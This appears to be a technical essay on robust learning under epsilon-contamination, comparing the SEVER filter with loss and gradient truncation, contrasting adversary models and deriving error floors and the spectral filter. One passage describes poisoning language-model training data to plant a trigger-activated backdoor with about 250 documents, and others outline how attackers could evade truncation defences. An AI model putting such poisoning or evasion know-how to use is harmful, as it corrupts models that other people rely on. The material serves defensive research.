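# Robust learning under epsilon-contamination: what the model assumes, and whether scalable truncation can replace SEVER

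## Why a few bad training examples can move a model

Robust learning is the study of training on data some of which is wrong. Statisticians have worked on the problem since the 1960s, at first for simple quantities such as an average. Over the past decade, computer scientists have extended the work to models with many parameters. The standard assumption, called epsilon-contamination, is that at most a fraction ε of the examples is corrupted and that the corrupted examples can take any form.

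SEVER and truncation are competing methods for learning under that assumption. SEVER, which Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues introduced in *Sever* (2018), compares examples with one another and removes those that pull the model strongly in a shared direction. Truncation, which is older and needs much less computation, gives each example a single number, such as its loss, and discards or shrinks the examples for which that number is large. Whether truncation can replace SEVER depends mostly on how averages of long vectors differ from averages of single numbers.

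### Training as averaging

A model has d adjustable numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector w. For each training example i, a loss function fᵢ(w) measures how far the model's prediction is from the right answer. Training looks for the w that makes the average loss over the n examples small:

R(w) = (1/n) · [f₁(w) + f₂(w) + … + fₙ(w)]

The goal of training is a low expected loss on new data from the clean distribution, which produced the uncorrupted examples. We can't compute that expectation, so we use the average loss over the sample instead.

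The gradient ∇fᵢ(w) is the vector of the d partial derivatives of the loss on example i. It points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and its length is the steepness of the rise. Gradient descent repeatedly moves w a small step against the average of all n gradients. Each step requires n gradient computations, so in practice most people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD takes each step using the gradient of one randomly chosen example, or the average over a small random batch (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016, *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*). Over many steps the random choices average out, and SGD follows roughly the same path as gradient descent.

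An example therefore influences the model only through its gradient, with weight 1/n. In a large dataset, a corrupted example with an ordinary gradient has almost no effect, but one whose gradient is n times the ordinary length can cancel the gradients of all the other examples.

In linear regression with one parameter, one corrupted example in a hundred can reverse the sign of the slope. Suppose the model predicts y as w·x, with loss ½(wx − y)² and gradient x(wx − y). If 99 clean examples each have x = 1 and y = 2, the best parameter is w = 2. The average loss is smallest where the gradients sum to zero, and adding one corrupted example with x = 100 and y = −200 moves that point to w ≈ −1.96.

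At this new w, the corrupted example has a loss of about 7.69 and each clean example has a loss of about 7.84, so a procedure that discards the worst-fitting example would discard a clean one. The gradients do separate them, with a size of about 392 for the corrupted example and about 4 for each clean one. Diakonikolas and colleagues report the same pattern outside toy problems, where outliers that resemble one another often have lower loss than the real data once the model has trained on them.

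### One hundred numbers

Averaging plain numbers is the simplest case, and truncation works about as well there as any method can. The whole numbers from 1 to 100 have a mean of 50.5 and a median, the midpoint of the sorted list, of 50.5. The trimmed mean is a compromise between the two. It is the average of the numbers left after dropping the k smallest and the k largest. With k = 1, it is also 50.5. Suppose someone replaces the number 1 with something larger.

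| Replacement for the number 1 | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 50.5 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| 1,000 | 60.49 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| 10,000 | 150.49 | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,050.49 | 51.5 | 51.5 |

As the bad value grows, the mean grows without limit. The median and the trimmed mean move by 1 and then stop, because once the bad value is large enough, increasing it further doesn't change which numbers lie in the middle. The median's drawback is that it differs from the mean on skewed data even when every value is genuine.

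John Tukey proposed the trimmed mean for contaminated data in 1962. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, work out how many points to trim and bound the resulting error. If we drop only k = 1 point from each end, a second huge value would survive and could make the estimate arbitrarily large, so k has to be at least the number of corrupted points. Their theorem uses somewhat more, k = ⌊εn⌋ + ⌈log(4/α)⌉, where α is the acceptable probability of failure. For 100 numbers, 1% corruption and α = 0.05, that means dropping six from each end. If the clean data have standard deviation σ, the error is then at most of order σ√ε, plus a term that shrinks as n grows. The user has to know ε, or an upper limit on it, in advance.

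No other method can improve on an error of σ√ε by more than a constant factor if all we know about the clean data is its standard deviation. Diakonikolas and Kane explain why in the textbook chapter *Introduction to Robust Statistics*. A distribution with standard deviation σ can have a fraction ε of its mass about σ/√ε away from the rest, which shifts the mean by ε · σ/√ε = σ√ε. An adversary can plant such points or hide them, and no amount of data will reveal whether they belong to the clean distribution.

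### From numbers to vectors

Gradients are vectors, and their dimension d can be in the billions. The obvious way to extend the median to vectors is to take it in each coordinate separately. Diakonikolas and Kane note that for clean data with a bell-shaped distribution and variance 1 in every direction, this gives an error of order ε in each coordinate, but the errors can add up to a total of order ε√d. With a million parameters and ε = 1%, the error is about 0.01 per coordinate and can reach about 10 overall.

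When the dimension matters depends on how the vectors spread, which the covariance matrix C measures. Its entry in row j and column k is the average, over all the vectors, of the product of coordinate j's and coordinate k's deviations from their means. The diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates, and the other entries measure how pairs of coordinates vary together.

The four gradients (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have mean (0, 0). Each coordinate has variance 2.5, and the off-diagonal entry of the covariance matrix is (4 + 4 − 1 − 1)/4 = 1.5. Three quantities summarise a covariance matrix.

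- The directional variance σ² is the largest variance along any single direction, which is also the top eigenvalue of C. In the example the points spread most along the diagonal through (2, 2), where the variance is 4. Neither coordinate shows this by itself.
- The total variance V is the sum of the variances over all directions, or the trace of C. Here it is 2.5 + 2.5 = 5. It is also the average squared distance from the mean: the four squared lengths are 8, 8, 2 and 2.
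- The effective rank is V/σ², here 5/4 = 1.25. The cloud of points is close to a line, so it has little more than one direction's worth of spread. For the square (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1), the variance is 1 in every direction, V is 2, and the effective rank is 2.

Vershynin (2010), in *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices*, gives the general rule behind these cases. Data that spread evenly over r directions and not at all over the others have effective rank r, however many coordinates the vectors have, so the effective rank can be far below d. If the variances along successive directions fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, the effective rank stays under 1.65 even with a billion coordinates. *Effective-dimension bounds in the central limit theorem for centered Euclidean balls* (2026) uses the same definition because the effective rank can stay moderate in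 very high dimension when most of the variances are small.

Truncation works poorly when V is much larger than σ². Suppose a model has 10,000 parameters and the clean gradients have mean zero and variance 1 in every direction. Then σ is 1, V is 10,000, and a typical clean gradient has length √V = 100. An adversary replaces 1% of the gradients with vectors of length 100 that all point the same way. These are as long as typical clean gradients, so any length limit that removes them also removes much of the clean data. The clean gradients mostly cancel in the average but the planted ones add up, so the average moves by 0.01 × 100 = 1, ten times the one-dimensional rate of σ√ε = 0.1.

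The attack is easy to see in the variance along the direction the planted gradients share, which is about 100, against about 1 in any other direction, given enough examples to estimate it. SEVER uses this difference to find outliers. Diakonikolas and colleagues reason that outliers do serious damage only when their gradients are both large and systematically aligned in one direction, and that such gradients must produce an unusually large variance along it.

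### Where bad examples come from

The risk of aligned errors depends on the source of the data. When annotators make independent slips, the resulting gradients scatter and many cancel. If they all misread the same instruction, their errors line up without anyone intending it. A badly calibrated instrument can have the same effect because it repeats the same error. Diakonikolas and colleagues cite gene-expression data, where mislabelling and measurement error create systematic outliers that take painstaking manual work to remove.

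Deliberate poisoning is the harder case, since an attacker can choose examples to suit the training method. The attacker may not need special access, because language models learn from text that developers scrape from the public web, which outsiders can edit. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the data for later training stages often come from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate. They used 250 documents to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters; 100 documents were not enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens (word fragments).

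A shifted average describes backdoors poorly. A backdoored model behaves normally on clean inputs, which rarely contain the trigger, so a method can keep the average loss on clean data low and still fail to prevent the backdoor.

### What would count as a substitute

The case for truncation is that it takes less computation and memory than SEVER. SGD already computes each example's loss, so trimming by loss needs one extra comparison per example. Limiting gradient length is nearly as simple. One version, which *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) credits to Merad and Gaïffas, sets a threshold τ at a chosen quantile of the gradient lengths and scales any longer gradient down to length τ. SEVER computes the whole gradient of every example, finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, and retrains after each removal. For 100,000 examples and a billion parameters,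 its table of gradients has 10¹⁴ entries, while trimming by loss needs only 10⁵ loss values.

Using less compute is no help if the protection is much weaker. One of two reasonable tests is whether truncation has a comparable error bound under the same assumptions. For convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no false minima), SEVER's bound on the excess loss is of order rσ√ε, where r is the radius of the region of allowed parameters and σ² is the directional variance. Truncation has proven bounds too. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay* (Jiang, Bai and Li, 2026) analyses SGD that shortens long gradients, against an adversary who inspects each gradient as it arrives and may replace a fraction ε of them. If the loss is also smooth and the run is long, the main error for small ε is of order R√(εV), where R is a limit on the distance from the starting point to the best parameters.

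The two results have the same dependence on ε. If r and R are similar, they differ by a factor of √(V/σ²), the square root of the effective rank. This factor is about 1.1 for the four gradients above and 100 for the model with 10,000 evenly spread directions. The results also assume different adversaries, since the one in the clipping result cannot see future gradients, while SEVER's sees the entire sample before choosing. Jiang and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on their dependence on ε by more than a constant factor, but their hard case is one-dimensional, where V and σ² are equal. Their proof therefore doesn't establish how much of the extra factor is unavoidable for clipping in high dimension, though the planted gradients of length 100 show that some of it is.

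Bounds of this kind describe the worst case and have large constants, so a method might fail that test and still do well in practice. The other test is therefore experimental, and requires comparable results under attacks designed against the method. Success against random label errors is weak evidence, because random errors do not adapt. Diakonikolas and colleagues used published attacks designed to evade common outlier detectors. On a spam-filtering task with 1% corruption, SEVER's test error was 7.4%, compared with 13.4% to 20.5% for the simpler detectors they tested and 3% on uncorrupted data. A fair trial of truncation needs attackers who know which quantity it uses. They would plant examples that the trained model fits well, like the one at x = 100, to evade trimming by loss, and examples whose gradients have ordinary length but all point the same way to evade a limit on gradient length.

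## What the epsilon-contamination model assumes

SEVER's error bound and the bound for clipped SGD hold against different adversaries, so comparing them fairly requires ranking the adversaries by what they can do. Most of the literature uses one of three versions of the contamination model, which differ in how much the adversary sees before choosing the bad points and whether it can also remove good points.

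### Three adversaries

Peter Huber introduced the oldest version in 1964, to describe measurements that mostly follow a normal distribution but include some gross errors. Under Huber contamination, every data point comes independently from the mixture

(1 − ε)P + εQ

where P is the clean distribution and Q can be any distribution. The adversary picks Q, and may know P and the learning algorithm when doing so, but has to commit before anyone draws the sample. The clean points that remain are an ordinary random sample from P.

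Oblivious contamination lets the adversary remove probability from P as well as add it. The adversary picks any distribution P′ within total variation distance ε of P, and the learner receives independent points from P′. Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A fair coin and a coin with a 51% chance of heads are 0.01 apart. Equivalently, if P and P′ are ε apart, there is a way to draw from both at once, called a coupling, in which the two draws differ with probability only ε. For the two coins, the second coin can copy the fair one, except that one tail in fifty becomes a head. With ε = 1%, an oblivious adversary could take the top 1% of a population's income distribution and move that probability anywhere else.

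Under strong contamination, the adversary knows the algorithm, inspects all n clean points, and replaces any εn of them with points of its choice. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove SEVER's guarantee against this adversary.

| Contamination | What the adversary knows | What it can do | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huber | P and the algorithm | mix in points from a distribution Q | additive, non-adaptive |
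| Oblivious | P and the algorithm | also cut away up to a fraction ε of P | total variation; general, non-adaptive |
| Strong | also every clean point in the sample | replace any εn points | adaptive; nasty noise |

Each adversary in the table can imitate the one above it. A Huber mixture is always within ε of P, so an oblivious adversary may choose it. Hopkins, Bahng and Zhang (2026) use a coupling for the step from oblivious to strong in their MIT lecture notes, *Robust Statistics*. The strong adversary pairs each clean point with a draw from P′ and replaces the clean point with the draw wherever the two differ. The number of replacements is random, but it averages εn and is rarely far from it. With 10,000 points and ε = 1%, the average is 100 and the standard deviation is about 10, so the strong adversary needs only a slightly larger budget.

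Authors use these names loosely. Hopkins and colleagues give "Huber contamination" as another name for the strong model. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2017), in *Robustly Learning a Gaussian*, use "strong contamination" for an adversary that sees the clean points but can only add new ones. The SEVER paper calls the strong model "ε-contamination" and proves its theorem under that model. The attacks in its experiments only add points, so its measured results come from a weaker adversary than the theorem allows. From here on, epsilon-contamination without a qualifier means strong contamination as defined in the table.

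### Does it help the adversary to see the data?

Some algorithms withstand an oblivious adversary but not a strong one. *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an algorithm that looks at coin tosses and answers yes if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. With 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and ε = 1%, an oblivious adversary can only bias the coin slightly, so the answer is still yes about 1% of the time. A strong adversary can count the heads and force either answer by turning over at most 50 of the 100 coins it may change.

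There is a general repair. Collect many more tosses than the algorithm needs, let the adversary corrupt them, and then run the algorithm on a random subsample of 10,000. The adversary no longer knows which tosses will count. Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, prove that this works for every algorithm and for every standard type of corruption. If the algorithm uses n points, the number to collect is of order

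m = n⁴ (ln k)² / δ⁴

where k is the number of different values to which the adversary may change a given point, and δ is the largest difference we will accept in the probability of any outcome.

In the proof, Blanc and Valiant show that every adaptive attack, once subsampled, is close to a random choice among oblivious attacks. For example, suppose the data are coin tosses and the adversary may change half of them. It can then make the whole sample heads or the whole sample tails, whichever takes fewer changes. No single biased coin produces samples like that, but an oblivious adversary who chooses at random between a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin does. In any such random choice, at least one of the oblivious attacks must do as much damage as the average, so an algorithm that withstands all of them also withstands the adaptive attack.

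This result is mainly of theoretical interest because it requires so many samples. For n = 1,000, δ = 0.1 and an adversary that can only delete points (k = 2), the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁵ points before its constant factor. If the points are vectors, ln k also grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. A better proof might lower the number of samples required, but not to n. Suppose the data are uniform over an unknown set of N values and the task is to estimate N. Roughly √N samples are enough against an oblivious adversary that removes values, because N can be estimated from the number of repeats. An adaptive adversary can see the repeats and delete them, and Blanc and Valiant show that the task then takes roughly N samples.

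When points can take infinitely many values, the repair can fail. *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries* (Lechner, Bie and Kamath, 2025) constructs a family of distributions that is learnable when an oblivious adversary adds points, but not when an adaptive adversary does, however large the sample. The paper describes the family as somewhat contrived.

A more natural task on which the two adversaries differ is mean testing. The data are Gaussian (normally distributed) with d coordinates and variance 1 in every direction, and the question is whether their mean is zero or at least some distance α from zero. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, work out how many samples this takes, up to logarithmic factors, when ε is well below α:

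- against an adaptive adversary, the larger of √d/α² and dε²/α⁴;
- against an oblivious one, the largest of √d/α², dε³/α⁴ and the smaller of d^(2/3)ε^(2/3)/α^(8/3) and dε/α².

With d = 10⁸, α = 0.1 and ε = 1%, these come to about 100 million and 4.6 million. With clean data, the figure would be about one million.

The gap comes from the test, which adds up all the samples and checks whether the sum is longer than chance would make it. The squared length of the sum depends on the angle between the total of the good points and the total of the bad ones. An adaptive adversary sees the good total and can shift every bad point slightly towards or away from it. An oblivious adversary has to guess its direction, and in d dimensions a guess is nearly perpendicular to the true direction, with a correlation of about 1/√d. The gap doesn't depend on the ability to remove points, since the oblivious adversary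 in this paper only adds points and the adaptive bound holds even for an adversary that does the same.

Probably little of this carries over to SEVER and truncation. Both depend on estimating an average gradient, and Canonne and colleagues note that robust mean estimation takes the same order of samples, d/α², against either adversary. Even in mean testing, the gap seems to disappear for fast algorithms. The same paper gives a quadratic-time test that needs no more samples than the adaptive bound, and evidence that no efficient test can do better even under Huber contamination. Blanc, Lange and colleagues proved that an algorithm needs no modification if it is a statistical query algorithm, meaning that it uses the data only through estimated averages of bounded functions. As far as they knew in 2022, every algorithm with a proof of robustness to adversarial noise could be written in that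 form. Keeping a training set secret is therefore a weak defence against poisoning.

### What counts as corruption

The model applies even without an adversary. Suppose a statistician designs a method for Gaussian data, but the real data follow another distribution within total variation distance ε of a Gaussian. By the coupling argument, the real sample looks exactly like a Gaussian sample with about εn points replaced. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that any method that withstands strong contamination also withstands this kind of misspecification, which was statisticians' original reason for studying the problem. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* lists ordinary causes such as equipment failure, data-entry mistakes and a subpopulation that a medical study failed to account for.

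The model does not cover small errors in every data point. If a faulty scale adds one gram to every weight, the corrupted fraction is 100%, even if the error is harmless. Rounding continuous data has the same effect. A continuous distribution has probability zero of producing a value exactly on a grid of round numbers, so its total variation distance from the rounded version is 1. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* treats such errors as a separate problem, that of the estimator's numerical stability.

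In supervised learning, each data point is an input x with a label y, and the adversary may replace both, as in the corrupted example with x = 100 and y = −200. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that several earlier methods for robust regression allowed only for bad labels. Bad labels alone are a much milder problem, because the attacker can't enlarge an example's gradient by choosing a large x. Some results on truncation by loss also allow only for bad labels, so they cover less than SEVER's theorem.

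### What the model takes for granted

The corrupted fraction has to be below one half. Otherwise, for any two distributions A and B, an adversary could replace half of an A-sample with points from B, or half of a B-sample with points from A. The learner would see the same even mixture in both cases and couldn't tell which distribution was the clean one. Estimation gets harder well before the fraction reaches one half. *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (2026) shows that when k of N points are corrupted, the best possible error is at least what N − 2k clean points would give. With 400 corrupted points among 1,000, the best possible error is at least that of a clean sample of 200.

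In list-decodable learning, the algorithm returns a short list of answers and succeeds if one of them is accurate. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2017) shows that this is often possible even when most of the data are bad. The reasoning is that bad points either resemble the clean ones and so can't bias the answer much, or look different enough for the algorithm to put them in a separate cluster. If a fraction β of the data is clean, the list needs on the order of 1/β entries, and for estimating a mean, one of them lies within about σ/√β of the truth, up to logarithmic factors. With 20% clean data, that means roughly five candidates and an error of around 2.2σ. To choose among the candidates, the paper proposes checking a small set of examples by hand. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

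As with the trimmed mean, the user needs an upper limit on ε. Overestimating ε is safer than underestimating it, but it weakens the guarantee. If the true fraction is 0.1% and the user assumes 1%, a bound of order σ√ε is about three times as large as it needs to be. Canonne and colleagues argue that their tests lose nothing by taking ε as given, because one can calculate the largest ε they can tolerate at a given sample size. That calculation doesn't show whether contamination in the real data is below that limit. SEVER's basic algorithm requires the user to supply σ instead, and stops filtering once the variance is low enough. The data alone can't determine both σ and ε. A sample of 99 zeros and one 10 could equally well come from an uncorrupted population with σ ≈ 1 or from a population with σ = 0 and ε = 1%.

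The clean data must therefore have bounded variance or bounded tails, because otherwise no finite error bound is possible, even with unlimited data. Suppose 99% of a population has the value 0 and 1% has the value M. The mean is M/100, so it is 10 if M is 1,000 and 10,000 if M is a million. An adversary with ε = 1% can replace the large values with zeros, so the learner receives only zeros whatever M is.

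The independence of the clean examples matters less directly. SEVER's theorem requires a set of at least (1 − ε)n examples whose gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction and whose average gradient is within σ√ε of the true one, at every allowed setting of the parameters. Diakonikolas and colleagues use independence only to show that a large enough sample will contain such a set. Dependent data could contain one but often don't. If 10,000 emails come from ten people, their average gradient may be far from the average over everybody's email, and removing outliers can't correct the difference.

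Finally, the model measures success on the clean distribution, which is a strong assumption when the "contamination" consists of real cases. A robust method may discard an unrecognised subpopulation in a medical study as outliers, and the guarantee would not cover those patients. The guarantee also does not cover backdoors.

### How small the error can be

If two possible clean distributions are within total variation distance ε of each other, the adversary can make a sample from one look like a sample from the other. If their means are a distance Δ apart, the learner's estimate is then off by at least Δ/2 in one of the two cases, however much data it has. The adversary can also make distributions up to 2ε apart indistinguishable by making both look like the distribution halfway between them, but this changes only the constants. We find the smallest possible error by looking for nearby distributions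 whose means are as far apart as possible.

If we know only that the clean data has a standard deviation of at most σ, we can build such a pair from the earlier example, in which a fraction ε of points lie σ/√ε from the rest. Hopkins and colleagues compare this distribution with one that has every value at 0. The two are ε apart and their means differ by σ√ε. The first has variance (1 − ε)σ², which is within the limit. When ε = 1%, the distant points are at 10σ and the means differ by 0.1σ.

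No pair can do much worse. Let Z and Y be draws from two distributions that are ε apart, each with standard deviation at most σ, and couple them so that they differ with probability at most ε. Their difference contributes to the gap in means only when it isn't zero, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Δ = |E[Z − Y]| ≤ √E[(Z − Y)²] · √ε

The variance of Z − Y is at most 4σ², so E[(Z − Y)²] is at most 4σ² + Δ². Solving for Δ gives Δ ≤ 2σ√(ε/(1 − ε)), or about 0.2σ at ε = 1%, so the right order is σ√ε.

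For vectors, the same argument applies along the line joining the two means. σ² is then the variance along that line, and neither the dimension d nor the total variance V appears. If a method for estimating a mean has an error floor that grows with V however much data it receives, that growth comes from the method rather than the contamination model.

Gaussian data allow a much smaller error. Two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means δ apart have a total variation distance of about 0.4δ/σ when δ is small. This distance equals ε when δ ≈ 2.5εσ. At ε = 1%, that is 0.025σ, a quarter of the gap under bounded variance. A Gaussian has almost no probability ten standard deviations out, so the adversary can't pass off points there as clean. Between these cases, the minimum error falls as the tails get lighter. The table omits constant factors and sets σ = 1, except in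 the second row, where it sets the fourth central moment to 1.

| What we know about the clean data | Order of the smallest error | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| bounded variance | √ε | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| bounded fourth moment | ε^(3/4) | 0.032 | 0.001 |
| tails no heavier than a Gaussian's | ε√log(1/ε) | 0.021 | 0.0003 |
| exactly Gaussian | ε | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

SEVER's theorem assumes only bounded variance, so the top row applies. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (2024) describes the rise to √ε as inherent in the weaker assumption.

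Sampling noise adds to these floors. For Gaussian data with variance 1 in every direction, *Robust Statistical Estimators with Bounded Empirical Sensitivity* (2026) gives the best achievable error as ε + √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors. With bounded variance, the corresponding error is √ε + √(d/n). For 10,000 dimensions and ε = 1%, the noise term √(d/n) falls to √ε at about a million examples and to ε at about 100 million. Unless data are plentiful, knowing that the clean distribution is Gaussian may make little practical difference.

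### The missing logarithm

For Gaussian data under strong contamination, efficient methods reach an error of order ε√log(1/ε). *Introduction to Robust Statistics* describes a method that reaches order ε, but it checks a number of directions exponential in d. Hopkins and colleagues state that an efficient algorithm can reach order ε, which is slightly more than the research literature supports.

The extra factor arises because variance checks can miss outliers. In a Gaussian sample, some clean points lie √log(1/ε) standard deviations from the mean, so an adversary can put its points there without any of them standing out. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) uses an example of this kind. With ε = 1%, moving 1% of the probability to 2.15σ shifts the mean by about 0.021σ and raises the variance only from σ² to about 1.04σ². An adversary that can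 also remove clean points from the tails can bring the variance back to σ², so a filter that checks only variance cannot detect the contamination.

*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) proves that no polynomial-time statistical query algorithm can do essentially better under total variation contamination. The result covers most known techniques but doesn't rule out a fast algorithm of another kind.

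The logarithmic factor disappears if the adversary can't remove points. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* gives a polynomial-time algorithm with error of order ε for an adversary that sees the clean data but can only add points. The algorithm examines many directions together, because a clean point may be far out in one direction but is very unlikely to be far out in many perpendicular directions at once. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023) notes that earlier nearly-linear-time methods kept the logarithmic factor even under Huber contamination.

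In practice the factor is small, about 2.1 when ε is 1% and 3.7 when ε is one in a million. No such factor arises when we assume only that the variance is bounded. Hopkins and colleagues show that an efficient filter then reaches the σ√ε floor up to a constant.

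## Estimating a mean when some points are corrupted: the spectral filter

For vectors, the σ√ε floor does not grow with the dimension, but the error of most fast estimators does. The spectral filter, introduced in 2016, reaches the floor up to a constant factor. It uses how the points vary together rather than how far out each one lies. SEVER later applied the same idea to gradients.

### Why a distance test fails

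In the earlier example with 10,000 coordinates, variance 1 in every direction and ε = 1%, planted vectors of length 100 moved the average by 1. If the clean data are Gaussian, no distance test can stop this attack. The squared distance of a clean point from the mean is about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 141, so nearly every clean point is between 98 and 102 away from the mean. A test that keeps these points also keeps the planted ones. In d dimensions the shift is ε√d, which is 10 for a million coordinates at ε = 1%, and collecting more data does not reduce it.

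The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, has the same weakness. Every data point pulls on it equally hard, regardless of distance. The planted points all pull in the same direction, with a combined strength of 0.01. If they move the estimate a distance m from the true mean, the clean points pull back with an average strength of only m/100, because they lie in directions nearly perpendicular to the shift. The forces balance at m = 1, which is again ε√d.

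No test can find every corrupted point, because an adversary can scatter them in random directions at distance 100 from the mean, where they look exactly like clean data. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, observe that we don't need to find these points, since their effects on the average nearly cancel. In a sample of a million, 10,000 of them move the average by about 0.01. To move it further, the adversary has to place the points in a similar direction.

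Agreement of that kind raises the variance in the direction of the shift. If the corrupted points shift the average by Δ, they lie an average of Δ/ε from the mean in that direction, so they add at least about ε(Δ/ε)² = Δ²/ε to the variance. With ε = 0.01, a shift of 1 adds about 100. To keep the variance near 2, an adversary has to keep the corrupted points within about 10 of the mean, which limits the shift to about 0.1, or √ε.

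The adversary can't avoid this by splitting the points among several directions. Suppose it forms k equal groups, each 100 away along its own perpendicular axis. The added variance along each axis falls to 100/k and the total shift falls to 1/√k, so the shift is still √ε times the square root of the added variance. With 100 groups, the variance along each axis is about 2 and the total shift is 0.1, as before.

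### What a small variance guarantees

The argument so far covers only particular attacks. To cover all of them, we need to show that a small group of points cannot move the mean far if the whole set has low variance in every direction. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gave the σ√ε floor, proves this for finite samples too.

Suppose a set of points has mean μ and variance at most s² in every direction, and we delete a fraction η of them. Let v be the direction in which the mean moves as a result, and let yᵢ = v·(xᵢ − μ) be the position of point i along it. The yᵢ average zero, and their squares average at most s². Write bᵢ = 1 for the deleted points and bᵢ = 0 for the others. Then

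|average of bᵢyᵢ| ≤ √(average of bᵢ²) · √(average of yᵢ²) ≤ s√η

Since all the yᵢ sum to zero, those of the surviving points sum to the same amount as those of the deleted points, with the opposite sign. The survivors make up a fraction 1 − η of the set, so the mean moves by at most

s√η / (1 − η)

Deleting any 1% of the points moves it by at most about 0.1s, whatever the dimension.

If two sets share most of their points, deleting from each the points the other lacks leaves the same set in both cases. The original means therefore differ by at most the sum of the shifts in the mean that the two deletions cause. If both sets have variance at most σ² in every direction and each lacks a fraction ε of the other's points, their means are at most 2σ√ε/(1 − ε) apart. This is the finite-sample form of the earlier bound for two nearby distributions, which Hopkins and colleagues call the fundamental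 lemma of robust mean estimation.

The lemma already gives us an estimator. We could search for a subset that contains 99% of the data and has low variance in every direction, and return its mean. The uncorrupted points form one such subset, and by the lemma any other will do nearly as well. But there are too many subsets to check. With 1,000 points, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose the ten to leave out. The filter replaces this search with a series of small deletions, using the direction of greatest variance to decide which points to delete.

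### The filter, step by step

The user sets a limit on the variance, somewhat above σ². With σ = 1, a limit of 4 is convenient.

1. Compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix of the remaining points.
2. Find the top eigenvector v of that matrix, which is the direction of greatest variance, and the variance λ along it.
3. If λ is at most 4, stop and return μ.
4. Otherwise, give each point the outlier score (v·(xᵢ − μ))², its squared distance from the mean along v.
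5. Delete each point with probability equal to its score divided by the highest score, and return to step 1.

In the example with a million points, the planted points have moved the mean to 1 along v. Each planted point is 99 from that mean and has a score of about 9,800. The clean points' scores average 2 because their variance is 1 and their centre is 1 from μ. The first round deletes all 10,000 planted points and, on average, about 200 of the 990,000 clean ones. The largest variance then falls to about 1.2 and the filter stops. It stays above 1 because, with 100 points per coordinate, some directions vary more than others by chance.

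Subtler attacks produce scores that overlap with those of clean points, and the filter then deletes more clean points. What matters is that the corrupted points hold most of the total score whenever the filter continues. The scores average λ, which is more than 4 at that stage. The clean points' share comes from two places:

- their own variance, which contributes at most about 1.25, allowing for sampling noise and earlier deletions;
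- the squared distance along v between their mean and μ, which by the lemma is at most about 0.01λ when 1% of the points are corrupted.

Together these make up less than a third of λ. Each round deletes points with probability proportional to their scores, so on average it deletes at least twice as many corrupted points as clean ones. Diakonikolas and Kane prove that the method works with any scores, as long as the corrupted points account for at least half of the total.

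An unlucky round can still delete too many clean points. We can bound that risk by counting the corrupted points still present plus the clean points deleted so far. This count starts at 10,000, and no round raises it on average. Because it also can't go below zero, it has at most a one in three chance of ever reaching 30,000, three times its starting value. So with probability at least two thirds, the filter deletes fewer than 30,000 of the 990,000 clean points before it stops. It has to stop eventually because every round deletes at least the point with the highest score.

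When the filter stops, the lemma bounds the error. The remaining set has variance at most 4 in every direction, at most about 1% of its points are corrupted, and it is missing only a few per cent of the original clean sample. Putting these numbers into the two shifts places the returned mean within about 0.4 of the clean sample's mean. This bound is loose, several times the floor of 0.1, but it holds for every attack. It also stays the same in higher dimensions if the sample grows in proportion, whereas the distance test's error of ε√d keeps rising.

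The stopping test only bounds the error in the mean, so corrupted points may remain as long as they shift the mean only slightly. The bound depends on the variance limit. A set that passes a limit of L can have a mean that is off by about √(εL), so a limit of 100 would accept the original attack, which shifts the mean by 1. If the limit were below the clean data's variance, the filter would keep deleting good points.

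### Why the deletions are random

If we know only that the clean data have bounded variance, a few clean points may lie very far from the mean. An adversary could place the corrupted points slightly closer in, and a rule that always deletes the highest-scoring points would then delete clean points first. Random deletion removes each point with probability proportional to its score, so on average it removes more corrupted points than clean ones, even if no corrupted point has the top score.

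Gaussian data allow a fixed cutoff, because we know how many clean points to expect at each distance. Diakonikolas and Kane show that when the variance along v is too large, there is some distance beyond which the sample contains several times as many points as a Gaussian sample would. Deleting the points beyond that distance removes at least two corrupted points for each clean one.

The filter can randomly decide whether to delete each point separately, which makes a bad outcome very unlikely in a large sample. It can also draw one random cutoff between zero and the highest score and delete every point above it. The expected number of deletions is the same, but the outcome varies more. Instead of deleting points at random, the filter can reduce each point's weight in proportion to its score, which removes the randomness but may take as many as εn rounds. Diakonikolas and Kane report that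 random deletion usually needs only a few rounds on real data with planted outliers.

### How the error depends on the clean data

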